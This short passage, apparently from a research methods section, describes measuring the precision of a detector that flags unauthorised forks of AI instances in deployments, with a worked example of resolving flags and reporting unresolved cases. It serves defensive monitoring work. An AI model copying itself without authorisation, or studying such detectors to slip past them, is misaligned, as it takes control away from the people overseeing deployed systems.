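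The trial on real deployments could measure precision directly. The researchers would take a random sample of the flags that remain after the second test and investigate each one to find out where the instance came from and whether it is authorised. They should report unresolved cases separately. If 50 of 100 flags are unauthorised forks, 30 are innocent and 20 remain unresolved, precision in the sample is between 50% and 70%.
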